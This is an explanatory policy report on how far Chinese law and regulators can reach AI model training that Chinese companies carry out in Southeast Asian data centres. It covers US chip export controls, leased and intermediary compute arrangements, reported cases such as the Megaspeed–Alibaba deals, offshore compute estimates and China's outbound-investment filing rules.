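# China's legal reach over AI training that Chinese companies carry out abroad

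## What it means for a government to have reach over training abroad

Several of China's largest technology companies train artificial intelligence models in data centres outside China, many of them in Malaysia and Singapore, where they can use Nvidia chips that US export rules have kept out of the mainland. Offshore compute means AI chips outside mainland China that a Chinese company uses, whoever owns them. The host country is the country where the data centre stands. The Chinese government has wide authority over these companies at home. How far that authority extends abroad depends partly on law and partly on the people and assets the companies still have in China.

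Training a large model takes chips, data, engineers and money. The engineers write code that feeds enormous quantities of text or images through the model. Thousands of specialised chips calculate the error in the model's outputs, and the code repeatedly makes small adjustments to the model's internal numbers to reduce it, over weeks or months. The result is a file containing those numbers, called the model weights, and anyone who has the file can run the model. The chips, data, engineers and money can be in different countries. A company can send money and data from Hangzhou to a subsidiary in Malaysia, have its engineers in China work remotely on rented machines, and copy the weights back to China when training ends.

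That last step is why the border matters for any promise China might make about AI. Suppose Beijing agreed with other governments to cap the size of frontier training runs (those that produce the most capable current models), or to report every run above a certain size. If the promise covered only data centres on Chinese soil, a company could train a model in Malaysia, bring back the weights and run it in Shanghai without breaking the agreement. Beijing could word the promise to bind Chinese companies wherever they trained, but its partners would then want to know whether Chinese officials could find such a run and whether the company would stop when told to. Similar promises from the host countries would narrow the gap, but only if those governments could see what foreign companies were doing in their data centres.

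### Why the chips are abroad

The current US controls on AI chips began on 7 October 2022, when the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted sales to China of advanced computing chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia responded with versions just below the limit, the A800 and H800, which exchange data with neighbouring chips at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) restricted those versions too. Nvidia then released a weaker chip, the H20, which the Trump administration restricted in April 2025. In August the administration allowed sales again in return for 15% of the proceeds. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, its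 second-best AI chip, in exchange for a 25% payment to the US government. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) examines this arrangement in detail. Since January 2026 US officials have judged applications to sell such chips to China case by case instead of presuming refusal.

Throughout these changes, the rules treated buying chips very differently from renting them. Since November 2023 exporters have needed a US licence to sell advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the buyer is a subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur. Some exporters doubted that this still applied, and the Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed that it did in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). The relaxation of January 2026 did not extend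 to such subsidiaries. Under the bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), an H200 bound for a data centre in China could qualify for case-by-case review, but one bound for a Chinese group's subsidiary abroad still faced a presumption of denial.

Renting was easier. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have restricted Chinese access to chips in third countries, including through cloud services, but the Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule. Chinese groups typically leased data centres from non-Chinese owners, according to *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips*, a Financial Times report in The Irish Times from November 2025. One Singapore-based operator quoted in the report called the region "an obvious choice". Since 19 November 2026, a US rule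 has extended licensing to chips for data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese groups, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The Chinese government, like the US government, is pushing chips offshore. After the United States allowed sales of the H200 to China, Beijing held Chinese companies back from buying it to protect demand for domestic chips. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) reports that by July 2026 Beijing was preparing to let selected companies buy limited numbers if they explained why a Chinese chip would not do. That month a US official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached the mainland and Hong Kong, according to *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). ByteDance and Tencent then received about 10,000 each, a tenth of what the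 United States had cleared them to buy. Beijing wanted them to keep such hardware outside the mainland and told companies that they could ship it to Hong Kong, according to *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026), which relays a Financial Times story based on two unnamed sources.

If that account is right, some compute is offshore because Chinese regulators put it there. They could do so without power over any foreign data centre because they were talking to companies in China about a purchase those companies wanted to make. Hong Kong is outside the mainland's customs border but under Chinese sovereignty, so Beijing can act there without a foreign government's permission, which it would need in Malaysia.

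### Making a rule and enforcing it

Lawyers call a state's lawful power to make and enforce rules its jurisdiction. Oxman (2007), in *Jurisdiction of States*, divides it into the power to make rules, the power to decide who has broken them, and the power to impose consequences, such as loss of liberty or property, by force. The first and last matter most for training abroad. A state may make many rules about what people do in other countries, but it is rarely allowed to enforce them there.

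The classic authority on a state's legal reach abroad is the *Lotus* case of 1927. The Lotus, a French ship, had struck a Turkish one on the high seas, killing Turkish nationals, and France objected when Turkey put a French national on trial for it. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, decided for Turkey by the casting vote of the court's president. Kamminga (2020), in *Extraterritoriality*, concedes that the case was peculiar but takes from it the principles that still govern the subject. A state may legislate for events abroad if it has a sufficient connection to them, but it may not use its official powers in any form on another country's soil unless custom or a treaty permits it.

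Territory is the most obvious connection. A state has authority over the people, property and activities on its soil, so Malaysia has the strongest claim over a data centre in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, no matter who owns or rents the chips. China likewise has authority over whatever stays in China, which will often include the parent company, its bank accounts, most of its engineers, and the training data until it leaves the country.

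A state may also regulate its own nationals, including companies, wherever they are. But a Chinese group abroad usually acts through a subsidiary set up under local law, and whether a Malaysian subsidiary of a Shenzhen company counts as Malaysian or Chinese depends on the test used. Oxman reports that many common-law countries go by where a company is incorporated and many civil-law countries by where it has its seat. Some states, for some purposes, go by the nationality of the people who control it. Control is the weakest of these tests. In the Barcelona Traction case, the International Court of Justice rejected Belgium's claim over a company incorporated in Canada, although most of the shareholders were Belgian. That case concerned a state's right to bring a claim over harm to a company, not its power to regulate one, so it doesn't settle the matter for China. Beijing can usually avoid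 the question by giving its order to the parent, which is Chinese on any test, and holding the parent responsible for what the subsidiary does. It can't do this when a company no longer has a parent in China.

The effects ground is looser. In 1945 a US federal court held, in a case against the aluminium producer Alcoa, that a state may impose liability for conduct abroad that has consequences within its borders. American and European competition authorities have relied on the idea ever since, though Kamminga finds no universal agreement on exactly what it covers. China could argue that a model trained in Johor and then offered to users in Shanghai has substantial effects in China. The argument would be much weaker for a model that was never used in China. A related ground covers foreign conduct that threatens a state's essential interests, such as its security, but the conditions for invoking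 it are poorly defined.

None of this entitles a Chinese official to inspect a data centre in Malaysia. Counting the chips, copying the usage logs or sealing a server rack there would be a governmental act on Malaysian territory, which Oxman says requires Malaysia's consent. Kamminga calls enforcement without consent "absolutely unlawful", even if the rule being enforced is sound. Consent is not always hard to get, since states grant it by treaty and police forces often make inquiries abroad through informal contacts, but Malaysia can refuse it.

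Without Malaysia's consent, Beijing has to act from within China. It can order the parent company to end a lease, fine the parent if it refuses, block the next payment, or question an engineer who flies home for the New Year. These are ordinary acts of enforcement on Chinese territory, even when they are meant to change what happens in Johor. An order to hand over records stored on the Malaysian servers is closer to enforcement abroad. Oxman notes that governments have protested, on grounds of sovereignty, when a foreign court tried to compel people outside the court's own country to produce evidence.

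The United States has more experience with this method than any other country, and its record is mixed. In 1982 it forbade non-US companies to sell oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. The affected states protested and passed blocking statutes, which prohibit local companies from complying with a foreign order, and the United States eventually suspended enforcement. Its chip controls have lasted better, partly because they apply to the product itself, even when one foreign company resells a controlled chip to another. China has no such legal hold on a chip that Nvidia designed and a Malaysian company owns and rents out, so its reach depends on its hold over people, companies and money.

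### Knowing about a cluster and being able to stop it

Legal power is of little use to a government that doesn't know where to apply it. Visibility is what a government knows, or could find out by asking, about who is training what, where and on how many chips. Control is the power to permit, limit or stop an activity and to have its orders obeyed. A government can easily have one without the other, as two invented cases show.

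A start-up's founders might begin in Beijing, then move the company, its staff and themselves to Singapore. The company might then announce on its website that it is training a model on 8,000 chips in Johor, wired together as a cluster to work on one job. Chinese officials could learn about the cluster from the announcement but could not stop it, because they would have no parent company to summon and no Chinese bank account to freeze.

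A Hangzhou company might use 8,000 chips in the same building through a local middleman. Its directors live in Hangzhou and nearly all its customers are Chinese, so a phone call from a regulator would probably end the training run that afternoon. But the lease is in the middleman's name, and no filing in Beijing mentions it. Officials could stop any cluster of this kind if they knew about it, but they don't know about any. A reporting duty might be all that Beijing lacks here, though it wouldn't help with the Singapore start-up.

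Licensing tends to give a government both visibility and control, because applicants have to describe what they want permission to do. Under the US rule of January 2026, for example, an exporter seeking case-by-case review must list the remote users of the chips who are in China or have a Chinese parent. Beijing's handling of the H200 is somewhat similar, since a company that must justify its purchase tells officials how much computing power it is short of. But the company is explaining only that purchase, so officials would not learn from the explanation about chips it already rents in Johor.

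### The four agencies

Four Chinese agencies hold the relevant powers, none of which deals specifically with AI training. Geopolitechs' *The End of "Business Only" Overseas Expansion*, a commentary on the outbound-investment regulation that took effect on 1 July 2026, describes each agency's role.

- The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's planning agency, examines the overseas investment project itself, including whether its sector or destination is sensitive.
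- The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) looks at the investor and the business arrangement abroad, and also licenses exports of controlled technology.
- The State Administration of Foreign Exchange (SAFE) supervises the money leaving the country, though since 2015 it has left most of the registration work to commercial banks.
- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) supervises the transfer of data out of the country.

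Chinese agencies or banks therefore review most of what goes into a training run, at least in principle. NDRC and MOFCOM oversee a new foreign subsidiary, SAFE and the banks its funding, CAC its training data, and MOFCOM the know-how its engineers carry. The chips are the exception. If a foreign operator bought them and they never entered China, none of the four agencies has an obvious opportunity to count them.

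Geopolitechs describes the three investment channels as a chain, in which a deal can fail because the ownership structure or source of funds reported to one agency doesn't match what was reported to another. Beijing could learn a good deal from this cross-checking about who is spending money abroad and through which companies. But the checks cover transactions, so an official can approve a subsidiary for "data centre services" without ever learning whether its machines are training a frontier model or recommending videos to shoppers in Jakarta.

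## How Chinese companies obtain computing power abroad

In a large AI data centre, one company often owns the building and supplies power and cooling, another owns the servers, and a third rents the servers to train models. A Chinese company can fill any of these roles, or it can keep its name off the contracts by having someone else act for it. Its choice affects which records Chinese officials could find and whom they could order to stop.

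Five arrangements cover most of what Chinese companies have done or could do. In their simplest forms they look like this:

| Arrangement | Who owns the chips | Who signs the contract | Who pays | Where the data and weights go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owned cluster | The Chinese group's foreign subsidiary | The subsidiary, with builders and chip suppliers | The group, by funding the subsidiary | Between China and the site, over the group's own systems |
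| Leased cluster | A non-Chinese operator | The Chinese group's foreign subsidiary | The subsidiary, in rent and deposits | To the operator's servers; the group can copy the weights home |
| Carried data | A data-centre operator | A foreign company that the Chinese developer sets up | The developer, usually through that company | Engineers carry the data out and the weights back |
| Intermediary | A local company, or an operator it rents from | The local company | The Chinese customer, through the local company | The customer sends data and collects weights remotely |
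| Relocated company | Usually a cloud operator | The company itself, from its new home | Its investors and customers, many of them foreign | Both can stay outside China |

Actual deals often combine these arrangements. Most public information about them comes from news reports that cite unnamed sources, sometimes supported by company filings. Executives rarely discuss the subject in public, but Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors in November 2026 that the latest US restrictions would limit the advanced computing power available to Chinese companies and slow their next models (Faisal 2026, *US Money and Nvidia Chips Built China's AI Hub in Southeast Asia*).

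### Owned clusters

Chinese cloud companies and data-centre operators are expanding across Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, according to Caixin's *China Tech Firms Drive AI Data Center Boom in Southeast Asia* (2026). Alibaba's cloud business has served customers from Kuala Lumpur since 2017. In June 2026 it opened two data centres in Johor, part of what Computer Weekly's *Alibaba Cloud opens Johor cloud region* (2026) describes as Alibaba's largest infrastructure presence in Southeast Asia. It opened a third Johor site in November, bringing its Malaysian total to six, according to ServerNews' *Alibaba запустила шестой ЦОД в Малайзии* (2026).

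Owning its machines gives a company the most freedom in using them, but it is the hardest way to get the best Nvidia chips. US licensing depends on where the buyer is headquartered, so Alibaba's Malaysian subsidiary can't buy them without a US licence. It could use chips that the group bought before the rule, or chips from another maker, and ServerNews reports that Alibaba is counting on substitutes for foreign AI chips. So Alibaba's ownership of a data centre is weak evidence that it trains its most advanced models there.

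According to Faisal, the New York Times counted 85 large data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand and found that companies with part-Chinese ownership or Chinese customers had built at least 29 of them. The count doesn't separate Chinese ownership from Chinese customers. The customers probably matter more for training, because they could rent chips that a Chinese owner was not allowed to buy.

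### Leased clusters

In November 2025 two people with direct knowledge told the Financial Times that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centres. They said such training had grown steadily since the H20 restrictions that April. The companies typically leased from non-Chinese owners.

DeepSeek was an exception, according to the same account in The Irish Times. It had built up a large cluster of Nvidia chips before the US bans and was training its models in China. Huawei had stationed a team of engineers at DeepSeek's Hangzhou headquarters to help it move towards Chinese chips. Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Huawei did not respond to the newspaper's questions, so the account depends on unnamed sources. Industry insiders also said that companies could not send private data abroad, so a model customised on a Chinese client's records had to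 stay in China. Offshore training was therefore only a partial substitute for training at home.

ByteDance leases computing power from Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian operator. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that the two companies planned to install 500 racks of Nvidia hardware in Malaysia, with 72 B200 chips in each, or 36,000 in total. Aolani would own and operate the machines, and ByteDance would use them for research and development outside China and to serve customers worldwide. Aolani had been leasing servers with H100 chips to ByteDance since February 2025. ByteDance was also considering a cluster of more than 7,000 B200s in Indonesia, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*, which summarises the Journal's report.

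It is less clear who was paying. The Malaysian cluster would cost about $2.5 billion, but Aolani, which began in late 2023 under a Cayman Islands holding company, told the Journal that it had only about $100 million of hardware. Someone had reportedly made the first payments. If ByteDance was financing the cluster in advance, it was coming close to buying chips in a supplier's name. That would matter to Beijing as well as Washington, because a large advance payment from a mainland account would leave a record at a Chinese bank, although a payment from ByteDance's foreign earnings might not.

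Nvidia and Aolani commented on this deal only in general terms. Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that it vets its cloud partners before supplying them and that the export rules deliberately allowed such clouds outside restricted countries. Aolani told Reuters that it fully followed the rules. The size of the order and ByteDance's part in it come from the Journal's unnamed sources, who described a cluster that was planned but not finished.

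In December 2025 Tencent signed a $1.2 billion contract to use 15,000 B200 chips through a Japanese cloud company, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Carnegie also reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's new capacity in contracts lasting five to seven years. A company that stopped a training run on Beijing's orders partway through such a contract would presumably still owe the rent, so it would have a strong incentive to use the chips for something else.

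### The hard-drive case

In early March 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with a suitcase holding 15 hard drives. The drives contained spreadsheets, images and video clips for training an AI model. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre. Huang and Lin (2025) reported this in the Wall Street Journal article *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs*, drawing on people involved in the trips and a document from the Malaysian company register. They do not name the employer.

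The engineers prepared for months, spending more than eight weeks in China refining the data and adjusting the training program because major changes would be difficult once the data had left the country. They divided the drives among four suitcases to avoid suspicion at Malaysian customs. On a trip the year before, they had packed all the drives in one piece of luggage. After loading the data onto the servers and training the model, they flew home with several hundred gigabytes of results, including the model's weights.

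The developer first used the data centre in July 2024, through a subsidiary in Singapore. Late that year Nvidia and its suppliers began to check more strictly who was using their chips, and the data centre asked the developer to work through a Malaysian company instead. Both businesses thought a local customer might attract less scrutiny. The developer registered a company in Kuala Lumpur, which took over the lease. The company had three Malaysian citizens as directors and an offshore holding company as its parent.

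Anyone who looked up the tenant would have found little to connect it with Beijing. In that respect the case resembles the use of an intermediary, even though the developer itself had created the tenant. Chinese officials could still have reached much of the operation, because the developer and its engineers were in China and two months of preparatory work took place there.

Reports differ on how much data the engineers carried. Huang and Lin wrote that the drives contained 80 terabytes, which most naturally means the total across all 60 drives, or about 1.3 terabytes each. Some outlets took it to mean 80 terabytes per drive, or 4,800 terabytes (4.8 petabytes) in total.

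Whether anyone needed to fly depends on whether the data came to 80 terabytes or 4.8 petabytes. Over a connection that carried a steady gigabit (10⁹ bits) a second, sending 80 terabytes (6.4 × 10¹⁴ bits) would take about 7 days, and sending 4.8 petabytes would take about 444 days.

The smaller figure fits better with the drives on sale at the time. Many cheap portable drives held one or two terabytes. The largest hard drives of early 2025 held a little over 30, so none could have held 80. A few solid-state drives built for data centres held more than 80, but they cost thousands of dollars each, and it would be odd to call them hard drives.

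The Journal reports that the engineers chose to fly because sending so much data over the internet could take months. The larger figure or a slow connection would explain this equally well. Sending 80 terabytes takes about 7 days at 1 gigabit a second but 74 days at 100 megabits a second, and a company sending data out of China could easily have had a line no faster than that.

A developer with a faster connection could have sent the data over the internet instead of carrying it in suitcases. Sending the results back is easier still, since 500 gigabytes would take a little over an hour on a gigabit connection. Customs officers could therefore miss a finished model even if they searched every engineer's luggage.

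Malaysia's trade ministry responded on 18 June 2025 that it was checking with other agencies whether anyone had broken the country's laws, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025). It had not announced a finding, but its description of the law suggested that it might find little wrongdoing. The ministry said that servers with Nvidia chips were not controlled goods in Malaysia and that data centres could make their own commercial decisions, but that circumventing export controls was illegal. Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China required its companies to obey local laws and opposed pressure on other countries to restrict cooperation with China. In his reported comments, he did not object to the data or the model crossing China's border.

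The developer was one of many customers for such servers. Adam Ooi, a director at a Malaysian family office, told Huang and Lin about investing $5 million in a fund that bought hundreds of Nvidia servers to rent to customers in China, Singapore and Indonesia. Ooi is one of the few named sources in these accounts.

### Speedmatrix and Alibaba

Megaspeed, a Singapore company, bought more than $4 billion of Nvidia chips over a few years. Its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, is the best-documented example of a local company holding chips for a Chinese customer. *Alibaba, Megaspeed's backer, co-founded a military-linked AI lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a New York Times investigation of how the business worked. Alibaba would promise to be a customer of a regional company such as Megaspeed. Megaspeed used the promise to raise money, then bought Nvidia chips and installed them in data centres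 that other companies ran. Alibaba and its customers could then use the chips remotely.

Two unnamed people described that method to the Times. Five said that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor built by YTL, a Malaysian conglomerate. Two also said that people sometimes smuggled chips meant for such data centres into China, a separate and more serious allegation.

Documents support parts of this account. In June 2024 Speedmatrix pledged computer and network equipment as security to Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company that Alibaba owns. Apex could claim the equipment if Speedmatrix failed to meet certain obligations. *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (Cheong and Liang, 2026) found that the pledge was still in force on 11 November 2026.

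Reuters then obtained internal Megaspeed records listing 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, worth about $13.3 billion in total. That figure overstates the business because it includes deposits, loans, amendments and overlapping transactions. Apex appears repeatedly as a customer. Two entries from March 2025 list refundable deposits of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems and $1.52 billion for another 440, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026). The records also include an $897 million agreement with a YTL company for seven years of data-centre space with 96 megawatts of power, which is consistent with the Times's account of the Johor site.

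Some of Apex's agreements closely match Speedmatrix's orders. One agreement covers 2,248 computing modules, and Speedmatrix ordered the same number of servers with H200 chips from Aivres, the California company that was also to supply Aolani. Another agreement, listed among Apex's transactions at $1.1 billion, adds 44,820 petaflops of capacity (a petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations a second). Speedmatrix had ordered 249 modules of Nvidia's GB300 system for $804 million. That is about $3.2 million each, a plausible price for a full rack of 72 chips. Nvidia rates each chip at 2.5 petaflops for the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, so 249 racks would supply exactly 44,820 petaflops.

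Speedmatrix therefore seems to have bought hardware to fill Alibaba's orders, much as the Times's sources described. Reuters could not establish which transactions went through, and the documents do not show who used the computing power or whether anyone in China accessed it remotely, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026).

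The companies deny wrongdoing. Alibaba said that Apex had never diverted restricted chips, in a statement quoted in Liang's *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks* (2026). Alibaba also denied any military work. Megaspeed has said that it complies with all applicable laws, including US export controls. YTL's power company denied helping China obtain Nvidia chips and said that it followed Malaysian law and US trade controls, according to SoyaCincau's *YTL Power denies helping China obtain Nvidia GPUs* (2026). A denial of diversion does not rule out remote use, because someone in Hangzhou can run code on a chip in Johor without diverting it.

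An official in Beijing would have had stronger grounds to intervene here than in a deal made purely through a middleman, because an Alibaba subsidiary, Apex, signed contracts and paid deposits. But Liang reports that Apex's immediate parent and its ultimate parent, Alibaba Group Holding, are both Cayman Islands companies, and that Alibaba Group Holding has contractual rights to the profits of Alibaba's business in China. In practice, an official who wanted to give the parent an order would have to deal with Alibaba's executives and operating companies in Hangzhou.

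Megaspeed may also have Chinese origins. According to Tom's Hardware, it emerged in 2023 after 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company, set up a Singapore entity with financial backing from the Chinese government. If so, some officials in China may have known of the business from the start, though they would not learn about its customers' training runs just by backing the company.

Governments outside China were the first to interrupt the business publicly. Malaysia's trade ministry said on 13 November 2026 that it had never cleared Megaspeed or Speedmatrix and was checking with customs whether they had re-exported any chips, according to AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026). Ten days later the United States put both companies and Apex on a trade blacklist. *Malaysia to warn data centres over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) reports that Malaysia then prepared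 to advise its data centres not to host or serve the listed companies. By early December the data-centre company DayOne had cut ties with Speedmatrix, according to Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026).

### Companies that have left China

A company founded in China can also move its incorporation, founders and staff abroad. It can then rent chips in its own name, pay with foreign investors' money and keep its training data and model weights outside China. Manus, which moved from China to Singapore, is the best-known relocation, but it is a poor example of offshore training because its AI agents relied heavily on models that other companies had trained.

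A company that moves entirely out of China may find chips easier to get, because the US test depends on whether its headquarters or ultimate parent is in China. But many companies move only partly; they might keep a research team in Beijing or sell mainly to Chinese customers. Their arrangements then begin to resemble an ordinary lease by a Chinese group.

### How much training the chips allow

The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations it takes. The number a cluster can perform in a month is roughly the number of chips, times the operations each can perform in a second, times the share of that speed achieved in practice, times the number of seconds in a month.

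Suppose that each of the 300 servers in the hard-drive case held eight H100s, a common design, though the Journal did not specify the chip. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second. Large training runs often achieve around 40% of the rated speed, and a 30-day month has about 2.6 million seconds. The cluster could then perform

2,400 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2.6 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations a month.

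A B200 is rated at about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. On the same assumptions, Aolani's planned 36,000 chips could perform about 8 × 10²⁵ operations a month, more than 30 times as many. The 249 racks in Megaspeed's records could perform about 5 × 10²⁵ a month.

Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The 300 servers would need about four months to perform that many operations. The Aolani cluster would need less than four days if ByteDance devoted every chip to one run, but real training runs would probably take longer because ByteDance also plans to serve customers from the cluster.

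Companies can train models far from their users, wherever land and electricity are cheap, because training consists of long calculations on a fixed set of data and doesn't require quick exchanges with those users (Fortune, 2025). But the chips within one cluster must exchange data very quickly, so a company could not easily use servers scattered across Johor, Jakarta and Osaka for a single large training run.

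ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives the most detailed estimate of total offshore compute in 2026. It measures chips in H100-equivalents, so a B200, which is about two and a half times as fast as an H100, counts as 2.5. Its central estimate is that Chinese companies could access about 1.03 million H100-equivalents remotely, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. That would be more than a third of the roughly 2.8 million China had access to in total.

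To get this figure, ChinaTalk assigned a range of possible sizes to each known project, the most important being a cluster in Johor involving ByteDance and the US company Oracle. It added ranges for American, European and other Asian data centres, and a multiplier for undiscovered access. A computer then repeatedly drew values from those ranges and added them up. The result depends heavily on the chosen ranges, and ChinaTalk calls remote access the most uncertain part of its calculation. It also doubts that Chinese companies could use this computing power for large-scale training, because of delays over long distances. That doubt is hard to reconcile with the Financial Times account of Alibaba and ByteDance, and makes more sense as an objection to using a million scattered chips as one machine.

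King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, gives a much wider range, from 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. The low figure adds up what reports say Chinese companies rent, and the high figure is roughly all the computing power on the world market that they could have rented. King thinks the truth is probably near the low end if the reports are accurate. The low end is close to ChinaTalk's figure, but the agreement is only modest support because both estimates rely partly on press reports of the kind described above. ChinaTalk also worked backwards from the computing power that Chinese models need and again got about 2.8 million for China as a whole, though that method involved more guesswork and does not separate out the share abroad.

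The deals with published chip counts make up only a small part of these totals. Aolani's 36,000 B200s and Tencent's 15,000 come to about 127,500 H100-equivalents, an eighth of ChinaTalk's central figure. The research group Epoch AI estimates who owns the world's AI chips, but its totals for China exclude chips that Chinese companies rent offshore. It also estimates the size of individual sites from satellite and drone images, cooling equipment and company disclosures. In October 2026 it put a DayOne campus in Johor at 584,000 H100-equivalents, more than half of ChinaTalk's figure for all Chinese offshore compute. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* lists the chips' owner as unknown.

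## Outbound-investment approvals and filings

A mainland company that builds or buys a data centre abroad has to tell several Chinese agencies, usually before the money leaves the country. An official in Beijing looking for offshore compute would naturally start with these investment records, which cover companies and capital in some detail. A lawyer could argue either way on whether renting chips counts as an outbound investment under Chinese law and so belongs in these records.

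### Getting an investment through

Suppose a company in Hangzhou wants to spend $400 million on a data centre in Johor. It plans to set up a Malaysian subsidiary and fund it from bank accounts in China.

The process would normally start with the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC). From March 2018 until the end of November 2026, the rules for this stage were NDRC's *Measures for the Administration of Overseas Investment of Enterprises* (2017), which lawyers call Order 11. The measures that replaced Order 11 broadly keep its framework, so it is still a good guide to how this stage works.

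Order 11 had three procedures. For an approval, officials judged whether the project should go ahead and could refuse it. For a filing, they checked that the papers were complete and that the project did not need approval, then issued a notice. For a report, the investor only had to inform them and did not have to wait for an answer.

| Type of project | Procedure under Order 11 |
|---|---|
| Sensitive country or sector, any size | Approval by NDRC |
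| Not sensitive, uses the mainland investor's money, assets or guarantee, $300 million or more | Filing with NDRC |
| Not sensitive, uses the mainland investor's money, assets or guarantee, under $300 million | Filing with the provincial planning office (with NDRC for companies under central government management) |
| Not sensitive, a foreign subsidiary uses only its own resources, $300 million or more | Report to NDRC |
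| Not sensitive, a foreign subsidiary uses only its own resources, under $300 million | None |

Sensitive projects include those in countries at war and those in weapons development or cross-border water resources. Data centres were not on NDRC's 2018 list of sensitive sectors, so the Hangzhou company would file. Chu (2026), in *China’s NDRC issues updated outbound investment rules*, mentions filing only for non-sensitive projects above $300 million, but Order 11 also required it for smaller projects with mainland money. For projects with such money, the threshold mainly determined which office received the filing.

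The company could sign its contracts before NDRC issued the notice, but it needed the notice to close the deal. *发改委11号令新规下境外再投资的事前分类监管制度*, a guide to Order 11 by the Chinese law firm Guantao, lists this among the ways the 2017 rules made the process easier for investors.

The company then goes to MOFCOM or its provincial office. MOFCOM's main rules date from 2014. A summary by the Japanese bank Mizuho, *商務部、国外投資に係る管理弁法を刷新* (2014), explains that they require approval for investments in sensitive countries or sectors and a filing for everything else. They apply when a Chinese company sets up a non-financial company abroad, or acquires ownership, control or management rights in an existing one. MOFCOM's rules are narrower than NDRC's, which also cover assets.

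In 2018 the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and six other agencies issued the *Interim Measures for the Reporting of Outbound Investments* (对外投资备案(核准)报告暂行办法). The measures require an investor to file for the company at the "final destination", where the money will be used for construction or continuing business. A Hangzhou company that invests in a Johor data centre through a Hong Kong holding company must therefore file for the company in Johor. MOFCOM also pools the information that the different agencies collect.

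Once the company has both documents, it goes to its bank, which registers the investment under SAFE's rules and sends the money. According to Geopolitechs, the bank must be satisfied that the transaction is genuine and complies with the rules, and it must know who ultimately benefits. If the bank has doubts, it can hold the payment, which will stall a project that depends on Chinese money.

### What the company has to disclose

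Applicants to NDRC have used standard forms that the commission issued in 2018. The Beijing city government's guide, *境外投资核准备案常见问题解答* (2021), refers applicants to these forms. Applicants name the investor and trace its ownership up to whoever ultimately controls it. They give the destination, the total investment, the Chinese share of it and the source of the money, and attach the investor's accounts, the internal decision to invest and the investment agreement. A company that needs approval also has to analyse how the project would affect China's national interests and security. MOFCOM's form covers the foreign company's name, location, line of business and capital.

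None of these forms has an entry for a cluster's number of chips, computing capacity or purpose, as they also have to cover projects such as mines and factories. The closest entry is a description of the project's main content and scale. One applicant might write that it was building 50 megawatts of data-centre capacity. An engineer could then estimate that the site could power about 36,000 H100s, at roughly 1.4 kilowatts for each chip and its share of the server and cooling. Another applicant might give only the floor area. Neither would have to say who would use the machines or whether they would be used to train models.

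Order 11 also let NDRC send an investor written questions about a major matter, and the investor had to answer them. Officials who already suspected that a data centre contained a large training cluster could ask about the chips this way, but they would first need to know which company to write to.

### What Order 837 added

The Regulation on Outbound Investment (Order 837), issued by the State Council, China's cabinet, has applied since 1 July 2026. It keeps the three channels but gives them a stronger legal basis. The earlier rules came from ministries, which have less power to set penalties than the State Council does. Those rules therefore mostly punished violations with orders to correct them or restricted access to preferential policies, as Geopolitechs explains.

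Under Article 2, an investor in China makes an outbound investment by directly or indirectly acquiring "ownership, control, management rights, or other related interests" in enterprises or assets abroad "through capital contributions, equity participation, financing, guarantees, or other means" (Geopolitechs' unofficial translation). Investors include companies, other organisations and individual residents. Because the definition covers indirect acquisitions, officials can follow an investment through a chain of holding companies.

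When other rules require an approval, a filing, a report or a registration of capital, Article 12 requires the investor to complete the procedure, submit truthful materials and cooperate with inspections. The Hangzhou company would therefore have to show Chinese officials its records in Hangzhou, which could include the construction contracts and perhaps the invoices for servers. The article doesn't add any filing duties beyond those in the other rules.

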